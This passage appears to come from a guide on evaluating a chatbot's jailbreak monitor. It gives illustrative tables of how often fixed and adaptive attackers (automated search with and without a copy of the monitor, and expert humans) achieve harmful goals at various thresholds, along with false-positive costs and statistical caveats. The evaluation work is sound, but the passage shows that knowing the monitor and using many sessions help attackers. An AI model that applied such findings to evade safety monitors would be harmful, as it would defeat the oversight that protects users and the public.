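The tester first tries one published multi-turn jailbreak per goal. Three adaptive attackers follow: an automated search with access only to the chatbot's replies, the same search with a complete copy of the monitor, and a group of experienced people who know the design but have only 10 sessions per goal. All three start again from scratch at each threshold. In the table, a goal counts as achieved if any of the three adaptive attackers achieves it within the stated number of sessions.

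**Illustrative results: goals achieved, out of 60**

| Threshold | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, 1 session | Adaptive, 10 sessions | Adaptive, 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off | 0% | 0% | 34 | 39 | 52 | 56 |
| Lenient | 0.7% | 0.08% | 9 | 17 | 40 | 49 |
| Middle | 2.3% | 0.29% | 4 | 9 | 31 | 42 |
| Strict | 5.4% | 0.68% | 1 | 5 | 22 | 33 |

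With the monitor off, the attackers achieve 56 of the 60 goals, so they are capable of causing the harm and most of the reduction is due to the monitor. The middle threshold prevents 30 of the 34 successes by fixed attacks (88 per cent) and 14 of the 56 by adaptive attackers with 100 sessions (25 per cent).

The monitor slows attackers down. Without it, they achieve 39 goals in the first session. At the middle threshold, they need more than 10 sessions per goal to achieve as many. This delay helps only if new accounts are hard to open. The monitor also wrongly ends 2.3 per cent of harmless sessions, or 2,300 a day for a service with 100,000 harmless sessions a day. The rate per message, 0.29 per cent, makes this problem look much less serious.

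Results for each attacker at the middle threshold show where the successes come from:

**Illustrative results at the middle threshold: goals achieved, out of 60**

| Adaptive attacker | 1 session | 10 sessions | 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that sees only replies | 2 | 11 | 24 |
| Search with a copy of the monitor | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| People who know the design | 4 | 19 | Not tested |
| Any of the three | 9 | 31 | 42 |

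The search achieves 36 goals with a copy of the monitor and 24 without one, so some of the protection depends on keeping the monitor private. People do better in 10 sessions than the search that sees only replies. Combined, the attackers achieve 70 per cent of the 60 goals within 100 sessions. If those goals are a fair sample of harmful goals, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 57 to 80 per cent.

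None of the attackers achieves any of the 10 goals that involve writing malicious software. The company can't conclude from this that the monitor is secure against such requests, because with zero successes in 10, the upper bound on the success rate is still 26 per cent. That bound is too low if somebody picked out the category after seeing the zero.

The company then changes the monitor so that harmless turns lower the running total more slowly. The tester resets the middle threshold using harmless data and replays the winning conversation for each of the 42 goals. Only 6 of these conversations still work. But when the attackers get a new budget, they achieve 37 goals, losing 8 of the original 42 and gaining 3 new ones. If the change had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 23 per cent of the time, so the test does not establish that the change helped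 against attackers who adapt to it.
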